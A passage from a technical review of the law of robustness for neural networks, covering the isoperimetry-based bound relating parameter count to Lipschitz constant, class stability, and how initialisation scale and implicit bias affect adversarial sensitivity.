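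The condition, called isoperimetry, means that a smooth function of a high-dimensional input is almost constant. The name comes from geometry, where isoperimetric inequalities relate the volume of a set to its surface area. Uniformly random points on the unit sphere satisfy the condition with c of order 1, and so do Gaussian inputs scaled to a length of about 1.

With d = 3,072 and c = 1, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 differs from its mean by 0.1 or more at fewer than one input in two million. For a function with Lipschitz constant 10, the same formula gives a bound above 1, which rules nothing out. To fit noise, a function must vary a lot from one random input to the next, so it must be steep.

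Images of cats and images of ships probably form separate clusters, which a single isoperimetric distribution would not describe well. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allow a mixture of such distributions.

### The proof

The simplest case has random labels, each 1 or −1, that the model must fit exactly. A function f with Lipschitz constant K, chosen independently of the data, has a mean at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say 1. By isoperimetry, f reaches 1 at a random input with probability at most 2exp(−d/(2cK²)). About half of the n examples have this label, and the inputs are independent, so the probability that f fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/K²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

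Training chooses a function after seeing the data, so the proof has to cover every function that training could choose. If the class contains N functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$N\exp\left(-\frac{nd}{K^2}\right) = \exp\left(\log N - \frac{nd}{K^2}\right).$$

This is tiny unless K is at least about √(nd/log N).

Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so Bubeck and Sellke make it finite by rounding the weights to a grid. If the grid is fine enough, rounding barely changes the output. With p weights and q grid values per weight, there are N = $q^p$ networks, so log N = p log q. Substituting this into the bound for finite classes gives a lower bound of √(nd/p) on the Lipschitz constant, up to a logarithmic factor.

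For an approximate fit, the proof splits each label into its expected value and a noise term $z_i$. A model's training error can be at least τ below the noise level only if the average of $f(x_i)z_i$ is at least τ/4. For a fixed smooth function, $f(x_i)$ is nearly constant and the noise averages out, so a correlation this large is very unlikely. The same count over all functions then completes the proof.

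The bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost all at least 1 apart, so a model can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training point. Storing the points and labels takes n(d+1) numbers, and the Lipschitz constant stays of order 1. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first saves parameters but makes the function steeper, at the rate given by the law. A model with enough parameters and a smooth fit can still be useless for prediction. This one outputs 0 at a new random point, because that point is also at least 1 from nearly every training point.

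### Noise and the size of the weights

Without noise, the theorem would be false. The model class might contain a smooth function that gives every input its correct label, and a model with very few parameters could then fit any amount of data. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of a real task as noise, but the proof doesn't cover this interpretation. They also point out that the theorem doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

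The weights must also be at most polynomially large in n and d. Otherwise, a single real number with unlimited digits could encode a list of every function one might need, so the number of parameters would not limit which functions the network could represent. Bubeck and Sellke show that this can happen even in a three-layer network, although their example needs a very complicated activation function.

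The original conjecture put no limit on the weights, but their theorem requires one, so it leaves the case without a limit open. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies that case.

The law also applies to large networks that have been compressed. If only s of a network's p weights are nonzero, s replaces p in the bound, and the original size enters only through a logarithm.

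### What the law predicts for real images

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. A WideResNet-34-10 has about 46 million parameters, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} = \sqrt{\frac{50{,}000 \times 3{,}072}{46{,}000{,}000}} \approx 1.8.$$

At face value, the network would need to be 3.3 times larger to achieve a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The constants weaken this conclusion considerably. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is wrong or mislabelled. In a two-class problem with labels of 1 and −1, flipping 3.3% of the labels at random gives σ = 0.36. For a perfect fit, τ/σ equals σ, so the bound falls from 1.8 to 0.65. The logarithmic factor for a 34-layer network of this size then divides the bound by at least 24, even if no weight exceeds 1. With one cluster per class, the theorem's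 explicit condition also requires over 438,000 images, more than CIFAR-10 contains. These constants are probably far from optimal, but the proven result doesn't rule out a smooth fit by this network.

The dimension is also uncertain. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an effective dimension in place of d, and they prove this for certain curved surfaces. They cite estimates of slightly over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger photographs. If CIFAR-10 also had an effective dimension of 40, the ratio would be 0.2 instead of 1.8, and it would be below 1 at any effective dimension under 920. The spread of the data also matters, since a sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r².

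Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST networks. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd is between 1 and 10 million, a closer match than one parameter per example. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images under ℓ∞ perturbations, but the law concerns training error and ℓ2 slopes. The range of dimensions is also wide enough to make rough agreement easy.

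"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" suggests that robust ImageNet models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. This range assumes an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. The paper also cites an estimate of 40, which would make nd, the number of training images times the effective dimension, only 560 million. By that estimate, the largest of those networks were already big enough.

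### Width, depth and the parameter count

The law depends on width and depth only through the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10, a fully connected network with four layers of width 2,048 has 14.7 million weights, about as many as one with 13 layers of width 1,024. √(nd/p) is therefore 3.2 for both, but the networks could differ greatly in sensitivity without violating the law.

The proof for deep networks does introduce the depth L:

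$$\mathrm{Lip}_2(f) \ge \tilde\Omega\left(\sqrt{\frac{nd}{L\,p}}\right).$$

This apparent advantage of deep networks over wide ones probably comes from the method of proof. A small change to a weight can grow from layer to layer, so the proof needs a finer grid for a deeper network, and a finer grid contains more functions. Bubeck and Sellke show that L can be replaced by log B, where B is the product of the layers' spectral norms, counting any norm below 1 as 1. If training keeps B from growing exponentially, depth almost disappears from the bound. Under He initialisation, each hidden layer multiplies B by about 2.8, so log B grows by about 1 per layer and the dependence on depth returns. Bubeck and Sellke know of no network in which depth actually gives this advantage.

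*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* derives a different condition, that a robust fit requires about log n layers of constant size. This is again only a minimum. For CIFAR-10 it is about 11 layers, and a network with 11 such small layers would have far fewer than nd parameters.

### More parameters don't guarantee a smooth fit

The law gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit, so a network with more than nd parameters can still be very steep. The proof does not describe which of the many possible fits training will find.

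*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies two simpler models whose trained functions theory can describe. A random-features model keeps its hidden weights at their random starting values and trains only the output weights. A tangent-kernel model is the linear approximation that describes lazy training. According to von Berg and colleagues, the paper proves that over-parameterisation is enough for a smooth fit in the tangent-kernel regime but not in a random-features model. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in robustness because they train different weights.

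The law also applies only to the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, because the steep parts take up almost no space. A small network could therefore have low average sensitivity despite a large Lipschitz constant. For the Barron norm, another measure of smoothness for networks with one hidden layer, there is no trade-off with size.

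### Other inputs and other losses

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry, and the bounds are weaker under weaker assumptions. One such assumption, a Poincaré inequality, limits the variance of a smooth function but allows more extreme values than isoperimetry does. The table shows the bounds for CIFAR-10 and 46 million parameters, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Assumption about the inputs | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant | Value |
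|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 1.8 |
| Poincaré inequality | n√d/p | 0.06 |
| Any distribution in the unit ball | √(n/p) | 0.03 |
| The same, with any number of parameters | $n^{1/d}$ | 1.004 |

The last two bounds are from Wu, Huang and Zhang, who present the √(n/p) bound as proof of the original conjecture for networks with polynomially bounded weights. But the conjecture uses the number of hidden units where their bound uses the number of parameters, so their bound is smaller by a factor of about √d. They also suggest that p of order n may be enough for a robust fit, but a weaker lower bound can't show this, and the stronger bound still applies where isoperimetry holds.

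The bound has another problem. Von Berg and colleagues show that without the factor d in the exponent, concentration arguments only constrain functions with a Lipschitz constant below 2 divided by the diameter of the input space. For the unit ball, that limit is 1. When √(n/p), including its constants, exceeds 1, the model has too few parameters to fit the noise, smoothly or not.

The $n^{1/d}$ bound arises because neighbouring points get closer together as more points fill a ball, so a function that fits their different noise values must become steeper. Wu, Huang and Zhang conclude that very large datasets hurt robustness whatever the size of the model. But in 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ would reach 2 only with about $10^{925}$ images, and the bound is that value divided by more than 768. If the effective dimension were much lower, the effect would start with fewer images, but the constant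 would still make the bound very weak.

The original theorem measures training error by the squared difference from the label, while classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. Bubeck and Sellke sketch an extension to other losses for models with a single output. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, prove the law for Lipschitz Bregman divergences, including for models with several outputs. For every loss in this family, as for squared error, the best prediction is the expected label given the input, so they can separate the noise from the rest of the label much as the original proof does. Cross-entropy on predicted probabilities is a Bregman divergence, but its slope grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches zero, so it meets the Lipschitz condition only if the probabilities stay above some fixed positive value.

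Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, approach this through the gap between training and test error under attack. Let $\hat R_0$ be the clean training error of a function with Lipschitz constant K. An attack of radius ρ changes each output by at most Kρ, so the training error under attack is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+K\rho)^2$. The expected test error cannot fall below σ², so

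$$\text{gap} \ge \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+K\rho\right)^2.$$

A model that fits the noise smoothly will therefore look more robust on its training data than on new data.

More and colleagues then show that the $n^{1/d}$ bound keeps the same order when attacks are allowed. The highest value that a smooth function takes within distance ρ of x is also a smooth function of x, with the same Lipschitz constant, so attacks barely enlarge the set of functions to consider. When the analysis covers only functions with small error, the bound does depend on ρ. Neither result involves the number of parameters, so neither shows that a larger network is more robust on new data.

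### A law for classifiers

A classifier's output jumps from one class to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability S, the average distance to the decision boundary. They consider a finite class of two-class classifiers in which even the best has a true error rate R* above zero. If a classifier's training error is at least τ below R*, then with high probability S is at most of order

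$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}, \qquad p = \log(\text{number of classifiers}),$$

provided p is at least n and d is large. High stability therefore again requires p of order nd.

The proof turns the classifier into a smooth function. The signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. By isoperimetry, few inputs are much closer to the boundary than average. Von Berg and colleagues therefore replace the jump at the boundary with a ramp of slope 2/S, which reaches −1 and 1 at distance S/2 from the boundary and changes the output at few inputs. By Bubeck and Sellke's argument, this slope must be at least of order √(nd/p), so S is at most of order √(p/(nd)).

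The result covers networks whose units switch abruptly between two values and networks with limited-precision weights. With 32-bit weights, the logarithm of the number of classifiers is at most 22 times the number of weights.

Real-valued weights are harder to handle because rounding them can change predictions. If the score is w·tanh(x), moving w from just above zero to just below it hardly changes the score but reverses almost every prediction. For classes with real-valued weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a limit of the same order on normalised co-stability, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This result is weaker because a small network could have low normalised co-stability and still keep most inputs far from the decision boundary.

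### Experiments with class stability

Von Berg and colleagues then measured class stability in trained networks. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They stopped training each network once it classified at least 99% of the training images correctly, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They estimated stability with several ℓ2 attacks on the test images, at radii up to 2.

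On CIFAR-10, stability increased with width in both types of network, though it eventually levelled off in the fully connected networks with eight hidden layers. The results exclude the narrowest of these networks because it did not reach 99% training accuracy in 400 epochs. Normalised co-stability followed the same pattern. On MNIST, stability also increased with width in networks whose hidden units output a step function instead of a ReLU, which supports the claim that the law does not depend on smooth scores.

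These results agree with the law in direction but don't test its formula. On CIFAR-10, widening the eight-hidden-layer networks from 256 to 2,048 increases the number of weights from 1.2 million to 36 million, so the limit √(p/(nd)) rises more than fivefold. Since it is only an upper limit, a flat curve would also have been consistent with it. Von Berg and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the finite stability of the best available classifier, beyond which more stability would reduce accuracy. Test accuracy was only about 50%, so these networks were far from the best possible classifier for CIFAR-10.

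The estimates also have errors in both directions. When no attack succeeded, von Berg and colleagues recorded a distance of 2, which is too low. This happened mostly in the largest networks, so it would hide part of any increase in distance with width. An attack can also miss a closer point, which makes the estimate too high.

MNIST was an exception. Stability rose steadily with width in networks with four hidden layers, but in those with eight it first fell. Von Berg and colleagues attribute this to unequal training time. The narrow networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99% training accuracy, while the widest needed two. Training on cross-entropy keeps pushing the scores of different classes apart even after the predictions are correct, so the narrow networks had more time to become stable.

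When the widths were extended to 16,384, stability rose again among the widest networks, which all trained for a similar number of epochs. When every network trained for seven epochs, stability rose over the whole range of widths.

The checks show that training time can reverse the apparent effect of width, but they don't fully separate the two. In the seven-epoch runs, the widest networks passed 99% after about two epochs and trained for five more, while the slowest narrow ones had only just reached it by the end. The new comparison therefore gave wide networks more training after they had fitted the data, whereas the original gave narrow networks more training. Stopping every network at the same training loss would be a fairer test.

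A final experiment used 784-dimensional Gaussian inputs labelled by a linear rule. At low variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off, but at high variance it eventually fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that high variance weakens isoperimetry, because the constant c grows with the variance.

Their theorem doesn't support this explanation. Multiplying every input by 10 multiplies all distances by 10 and c by 100. The limit on stability is proportional to √c, so it also grows tenfold, and the predicted relationship with width stays the same. The fall in stability more likely comes from how training or the attacks respond to larger inputs. Von Berg and colleagues say that confirming the pattern would require testing more widths and more complex datasets.

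## How the size of the starting weights shapes the trained network

The size of the starting weights helps determine which of the possible fits training finds, a question the law of robustness leaves open. Very small weights have to move a long way before the network can fit its labels. Larger weights can stay close to their starting values, and the trained network then keeps much of the sensitivity to input perturbations that came from those random values.

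### How far the weights have to move

In a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, one output score and MNIST inputs scaled to length 1, the score can't be larger than the product of the norms of the two weight matrices (each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Under He initialisation, these norms start at about 45 and 1.4. Moving the first matrix by a distance of about 1, or 2% of its norm, can change the score of one image by 1, so training can be lazy, meaning that the weights stay close to their starting values.

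If every weight instead has a standard deviation of 1/m², the norms start at 0.00085 and 0.00003. Their product must grow by a factor of 38 million before any image can have a score of 1. By that point, the random starting values are a negligible part of the trained weights.

Zhu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for non-lazy training at any depth. They divide the output by a constant α, which has the same effect as shrinking the weights. They assume a single score, a width far above the input dimension d, at least one label of constant size, and training that succeeds in fitting the data. If

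$$\alpha \gg \Big(m^{3/2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\beta_l\Big)^{L},$$

then with high probability every weight matrix moves, at some point in training, by many times its starting norm:

$$\sup_{t\ge 0}\ \frac{\|W_l(t)-W_l(0)\|_F}{\|W_l(0)\|_F} \gg 1 \quad\text{for every layer } l.$$

If α = 1 and the starting weights in every layer have a standard deviation of 1/m², the right side of the condition is $(L/\sqrt m)^L$, which is small when m is much larger than L². A network that does not meet the condition may still leave the lazy regime.

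For two layers, Zhu and colleagues also bound average sensitivity. The weights start with standard deviation $m^{-c}$, where c is at least 1.5, and the width is far above n², where n is the number of training examples. Early in training, with high probability,

$$\frac{\mathcal P(f_t,\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{n\log m}+n}{m^{c-1}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n^3m}}+\frac{1}{m^{c-1/2}}\right).$$

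The bound falls as the width m grows. Zhu and colleagues give the rate as $m^{-2.5}$ for c = 2 and $m^{-4.5}$ for c = 3, but these rates come from the second term in the brackets alone. When m is far above n², the first term is larger, and the bound falls only as $m^{-1.5}$ for c = 2 and $m^{-2.5}$ for c = 3.

The theorem applies only very early in training. With 100 examples, a million hidden units and c = 2, its bound is about 10⁻¹⁰ε, leaving out constants. A network whose MNIST scores have an average size of 1 has an average sensitivity of at least 0.028ε, so the theorem describes a network whose scores still have an average size of around five billionths. Covering all 60,000 MNIST images would require a width far above 3.6 billion.

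In the experiments, two-layer networks whose starting weights had standard deviation 1/m² ended with much lower average sensitivity on MNIST than networks with He initialisation. Their sensitivity also fell steadily as width increased, without the initial rise that Zhu and colleagues found in lazy training. Their weights moved much further relative to their starting size, so the comparison covered two different regimes.

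The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the wider networks also started from much smaller weights. Their initial weights had a standard deviation of 1/m², where m is the width, which is about a million times smaller at a width of 16,384 than at a width of 16. The wide networks' weights therefore had further to grow in the same 50 epochs, so their scores may still have been small. The theorem also doesn't separate the effect of width from that of the starting weights.

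*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) analyses fully trained networks, random-features models and tangent-kernel models separately. It covers the tangent-kernel model both with and without the term that comes from the starting weights. Part of that term can remain even when training is not lazy.

### Directions that training never corrects

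Suppose one corner pixel is black in every training image. The first-layer weights on that pixel always multiply zero during training, so they receive no gradient and keep their random starting values. If an attacker then brightens the pixel, those random weights affect the network's output.

If all the training inputs lie in a subspace P, gradient descent never changes the part of each first-layer weight vector at right angles to P. This is because, for a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer unit's weights is a multiple of the input, so gradient descent changes these weights only by adding multiples of training inputs. The result holds at any depth and for any loss that depends only on the outputs. It can fail for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, because its steps can leave P.

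A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows the effect:

$$f(x)=\phi(w_1\cdot x)-\phi(w_2\cdot x), \qquad w_1=(0.6,\,-1.5), \quad w_2=(0.6,\,1.5).$$

The only training example is (1, 0) with label 1, and only the hidden units' weights change. The score starts at 0. Training raises the first entry of $w_1$ and lowers the first entry of $w_2$ by the same amount until the score reaches 1, which gives $w_1=(1.1,-1.5)$ and $w_2=(0.1,1.5)$. If an attacker moves the input to (1, t), the score becomes 1 − 3t, so the class changes at t = 1/3.

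With starting weights ten times smaller, training ends near $w_1=(1,-0.15)$ and $w_2=(0,0.15)$. The score at (1, t) is then 1 − 0.3t, so the attacker needs a step of 3.3. Both networks fit the training example equally well.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate this leftover sensitivity for a two-layer network with fixed output weights of $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Let β be the standard deviation of the starting first-layer weights, $d_\perp$ the number of dimensions at right angles to P, and k the number of units that are active at an input in P. The gradient at right angles to P adds up the untrained parts of the active units' weights, each multiplied by its output weight. Which units are active depends only on the parts of the weights inside P, so the untrained parts are still independent Gaussian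 vectors. The norm of their weighted sum is therefore about

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{k\,d_\perp}{m}}.$$

Melamed and colleagues prove that the true norm is within a factor of √2 of this value. The upper and lower bounds each fail with probability at most $e^{-d_\perp/16}$.

MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions leave 752 of the 784 dimensions unused. If half the units are active and β² = 1/d, the leftover gradient has a norm of 0.69. For an input of length 28 (about 1 per pixel) with a score of 5, a step of about 7.2, or a quarter of the input's length, cancels the score to first order. In 150,528 dimensions, the size of a 224×224 colour image, the step would be about the same but under 2% of the input's length. The exact dimension of the data matters less, since the leftover gradient would still have a norm of 0.5 if the MNIST images filled half of the 784 dimensions.

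Because units may switch on or off as the input changes, Melamed and colleagues also prove that there is a perturbation that changes the class, and that its direction is the same for different inputs, up to sign. Their proof requires $d_\perp$ to be at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most three hidden units for the projected MNIST images.

The leftover gradient is proportional to β, so smaller starting weights reduce it. Melamed and colleagues suggest $\beta = 1/(\sqrt2\,d)$, which for MNIST is 40 times smaller than the usual value. The leftover gradient is then at most $1/\sqrt d$, so cancelling a score of 1 takes a step about as long as the input.

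Weight decay has the same effect as smaller starting weights, but acts gradually. Each training step multiplies the untrained part of the weights by 1 − ημ, where η is the learning rate and μ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and μ = 0.0005, reducing the leftover gradient tenfold takes about 46,000 steps. Without weight decay, longer training helps only by raising the scores, which is slow under the logistic loss because raising the score from 5 to 10 requires reducing the loss from 0.007 to 0.00005.

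Melamed and colleagues tested the effect in three-layer networks by dividing the starting weights of the first layer by increasing factors. They used random points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. After training, they attacked 200 points with PGD. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks at right angles to the data subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks within it.

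Real images don't lie exactly in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues find that 216 dimensions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 hold the same share in MNIST. The remaining 5% produces a weak gradient in the other directions, so training corrects the weights there slowly. The theory doesn't establish how much of the random part survives training on unprojected images.

Depth limits how small the starting weights can be. In a simple model, all L layers have the same size s, and each grows at the rate $s^{L-1}$ because its gradient contains the product of the other layers' sizes. Growing from s = 0.01 to s = 1 takes 4.6 units of time with two layers and about 5,000 with four. Small starting weights could therefore prevent a deep network from training, even if they would only delay a shallow one.

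### Why a small start is no guarantee

Small starting weights remove random sensitivity, but a network can also learn to be sensitive. Theory can describe this for two-layer ReLU networks trained for a very long time on the logistic loss. The weights of such a network keep growing even after it classifies every training example correctly. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) showed that, under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the direction of the weight vector θ converges to a stationary point of the problem

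$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Training tends towards networks that separate the classes with small weights. Researchers call this tendency the implicit bias of the training method. The final direction of the weights meets the same conditions for any starting weights from which training succeeds.

In a linear classifier, small weights at a fixed margin mean a large distance to the decision boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that this fails with a hidden layer. In their simplest example, there are d training inputs at right angles to each other, each of length √d, and half belong to each class. Two networks with one hidden unit per input both give every training input a score of exactly 1 or −1:

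| | Robust network | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of unit j | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Bias of unit j | −1 | 0 |
| Units close to switching on at a training input | none | all the others |
| Step needed to reach the boundary, d = 784 | 14 | 1.4 |

In the robust network, the negative biases keep every unit switched off except the one for the current input, so an attacker has to move the input a long way before another one switches on. Without biases, the other units are exactly at their thresholds, and a small step towards all the inputs of the opposite class switches on half the network at once. The biases improve robustness but also increase the norm of the network's weights.

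Vardi and colleagues prove the general result for inputs of length √d that are nearly at right angles. For these inputs, there is a robust network whose classifications change only under perturbations with a length of order √d. But at every stationary point of the problem above, a single perturbation of order √(d/n), added or subtracted, changes the class of every training example, provided that both classes make up a fixed share of the data. Neither width nor initialisation appears in the result.

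The theorem covers only small datasets. It requires

$$n \le \frac{d+1}{3\left(\max_{i\neq j}|x_i\cdot x_j|+1\right)}.$$

Two random inputs of length 28 in 784 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 28 in absolute value, so the condition allows fewer than ten such examples. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger datasets, with random inputs in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, random labels and up to $d^{1.5}$ examples. They trained the networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predicted class of all of them. With as many examples as dimensions, the length of this perturbation hardly changed between network widths of 100 and 8,000.

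In von Berg and colleagues' class-stability experiments, width usually helped, but those networks learned real images with meaningful labels and stopped training much earlier.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extend the theory to test inputs and to much larger training sets in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form K clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The trained network classifies new points correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/K) changes its predictions. They also construct a network of K or more units that withstands perturbations of length √d/8. Again, width and initialisation don't affect the conclusion.

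The trained network is fragile because it responds to too many clusters at once. The robust network has one unit for each cluster, and near a given input only that cluster's unit is active. The trained network resembles a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all K cluster centres, each signed by its class, so an attacker can move the input a little along every centre and the K small changes add up.

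This theorem's conditions are demanding too. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions and cluster centres exactly at right angles to one another, it allows at most nine clusters when each has a radius of about 1. It allows none if each cluster's width equals its centre's distance from the origin.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, trace poor robustness to individual hidden units. They prove that gradient descent makes each unit's weights an average of cluster centres, even when using the centres separately would allow a more robust classifier. They report the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and argue that more detailed supervision can make the network more robust.

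Very small starting weights make it easier to follow how hidden units come to average over groups of examples, because training then has two phases, as *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) explains. The units' weight vectors first turn while they are still small, then grow along the directions they have reached. The paper's data consist of K subclasses, with centres of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the labels show only which of two classes each example belongs to. In a ReLU network, every subclass that activates a unit pulls on it equally, so the unit tends to turn towards the average direction of a whole class. An attacker can then lower a score of 1 to zero by shifting the input by 1/K along the direction of each of the K centres, a combined shift of length only 1/√K.

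Min and Vidal avoid the averaging by changing the activation function to

$$\frac{\phi(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

For p = 1, this activation is the ordinary ReLU. For p = 3, the pull of each subclass on a unit also depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them, so the closest subclass pulls hardest. Each unit then tends to align with a single subclass centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of up to about 0.71, regardless of the number of subclasses. The limit for the ReLU classifier is 0.32 with ten subclasses.

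The robustness of these two classifiers is proven when the subclasses are tight enough, but it is only a conjecture that training ends at them. Min and Vidal prove only the part of this conjecture about how units turn near these directions, and only on a simplified dataset. They also ran simulations with ten subclasses, 1,000 input dimensions and 2,000 hidden units, starting from weights of standard deviation 10⁻⁷ and training for 200,000 epochs. The networks came close to the predicted classifiers for both p = 1 and p = 3.

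Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell odd from even MNIST digits, using standard He initialisation rather than small starting weights. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks still increased with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with the ReLU. The units did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement.

### Experiments that vary the initialisation

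*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that differed only in how their starting weights were drawn. Most of the tests used graph convolutional networks, which classify the nodes of a graph. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours and then applies a weight matrix. In the two main datasets, Cora and CiteSeer, the nodes are scientific papers and the links are citations. The attacks changed between 10% and 40% of the links.

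Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer networks ten times in each setting, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. When they increased the variance of Gaussian starting weights, the networks lost more accuracy under attack. For attacks on 30% or 40% of the links, the choice of variance made a difference of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scaling up uniform starting weights, or orthogonal ones (matrices that preserve lengths before scaling), also made the networks more vulnerable.

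Weights that stay close to their random starting values could explain this. Only some of the papers have labels during training, so training may barely change the weights on features that are rare among those papers and their neighbours. A new link can bring such features into a paper's neighbourhood. Ennadir and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They explain the results with a bound that also covers ordinary networks. After t training steps, a perturbation of size ε changes the output by at most

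$$\varepsilon\prod_{l=1}^{L}\left(2^t\,\|W_l(0)\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_l^*\|\right),$$

where $W_l^*$ is the weight matrix to which training converges. The bound grows with the starting weights and with training time, and Ennadir and colleagues conclude that both make a network more vulnerable.

The bound is too loose to support that conclusion. Its proof allows the distance between the current and final weights to double at every step, even though it assumes that training converges to the final weights. For two layers and 50 steps, the doubling alone gives a factor of about 10³⁰. A smaller learning rate reduces the growth per step, but the growth is still exponential over long training. The influence of the starting weights would fade if the loss were strongly convex, meaning that it curved upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount, but the loss of a ReLU network is not strongly convex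 in its weights. The bound also treats the final weights as given, although they can depend on the starting weights.

The experiments support the claim about training time better than the bound does. On both citation graphs, accuracy under attack rose during training and then fell, while clean accuracy rose and levelled off. Comparing initialisations after a fixed number of epochs can therefore confuse the effect of the starting weights with that of training time, because networks that start from different weights may be at different points in this rise and fall.

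The largest difference came from an ordinary network on MNIST. Ennadir and colleagues compared uniform, orthogonal, He and Xavier initialisation, the last of which sets the variance from a layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. Clean accuracy was similar for all four, but under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, the best and worst differed by around 60 percentage points. These schemes differ in the shape of the distribution as well as its scale, so the comparison doesn't show that scale alone caused the gap. Melamed and colleagues restricted attacks to directions inside or outside the main dimensions of the images. Doing the same here would show how much of the gap came from weights that training never corrected.

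## Measurements on networks trained without attacks

Most theorems about trained networks cover network sizes or data not used in practice, so the effect of width and depth under ordinary training has to be studied mainly by experiment. Experiments on width largely agree that sensitivity peaks when a network is only just large enough to fit its training data, and falls as the network gets wider beyond that point. Experiments on depth give conflicting results, and most of them change something else along with the depth.

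### The gradient of the predicted probabilities

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained over 335,000 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 and depths from 2 to 65. The activation function, optimiser, learning rate and size of the starting weights also varied. Their main comparison on CIFAR-10 used 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly.

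Novak and colleagues measured how fast the predicted class probabilities change with the input, averaged over test images. Networks whose probabilities changed more slowly tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. They conjecture that a large network has many robust solutions available, while a small one needs extreme weights to fit the same data.

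The experiment can't isolate the effect of width, because all the settings varied at once. For example, the few networks with 65,536 units per layer all had a depth of 2.

The probability gradient also depends heavily on confidence. With two classes, let g be the difference between their scores and p the probability of the predicted class. Then

$$\|\nabla_x p\| = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x g\|.$$

If p is 0.99 and all the scores double, no prediction changes and the gradient of g doubles. But p rises to 0.9999, and the probability gradient becomes about 49 times smaller. A small probability gradient can therefore reflect a network's confidence rather than a distant decision boundary. Novak and colleagues found misclassified test images with gradients many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

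### Width and the interpolation threshold

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, varied only the width and measured the gradient of the scores. Their lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm at any training example. Their upper estimate is the product of the layers' spectral norms. They also recorded the average gradient norm.

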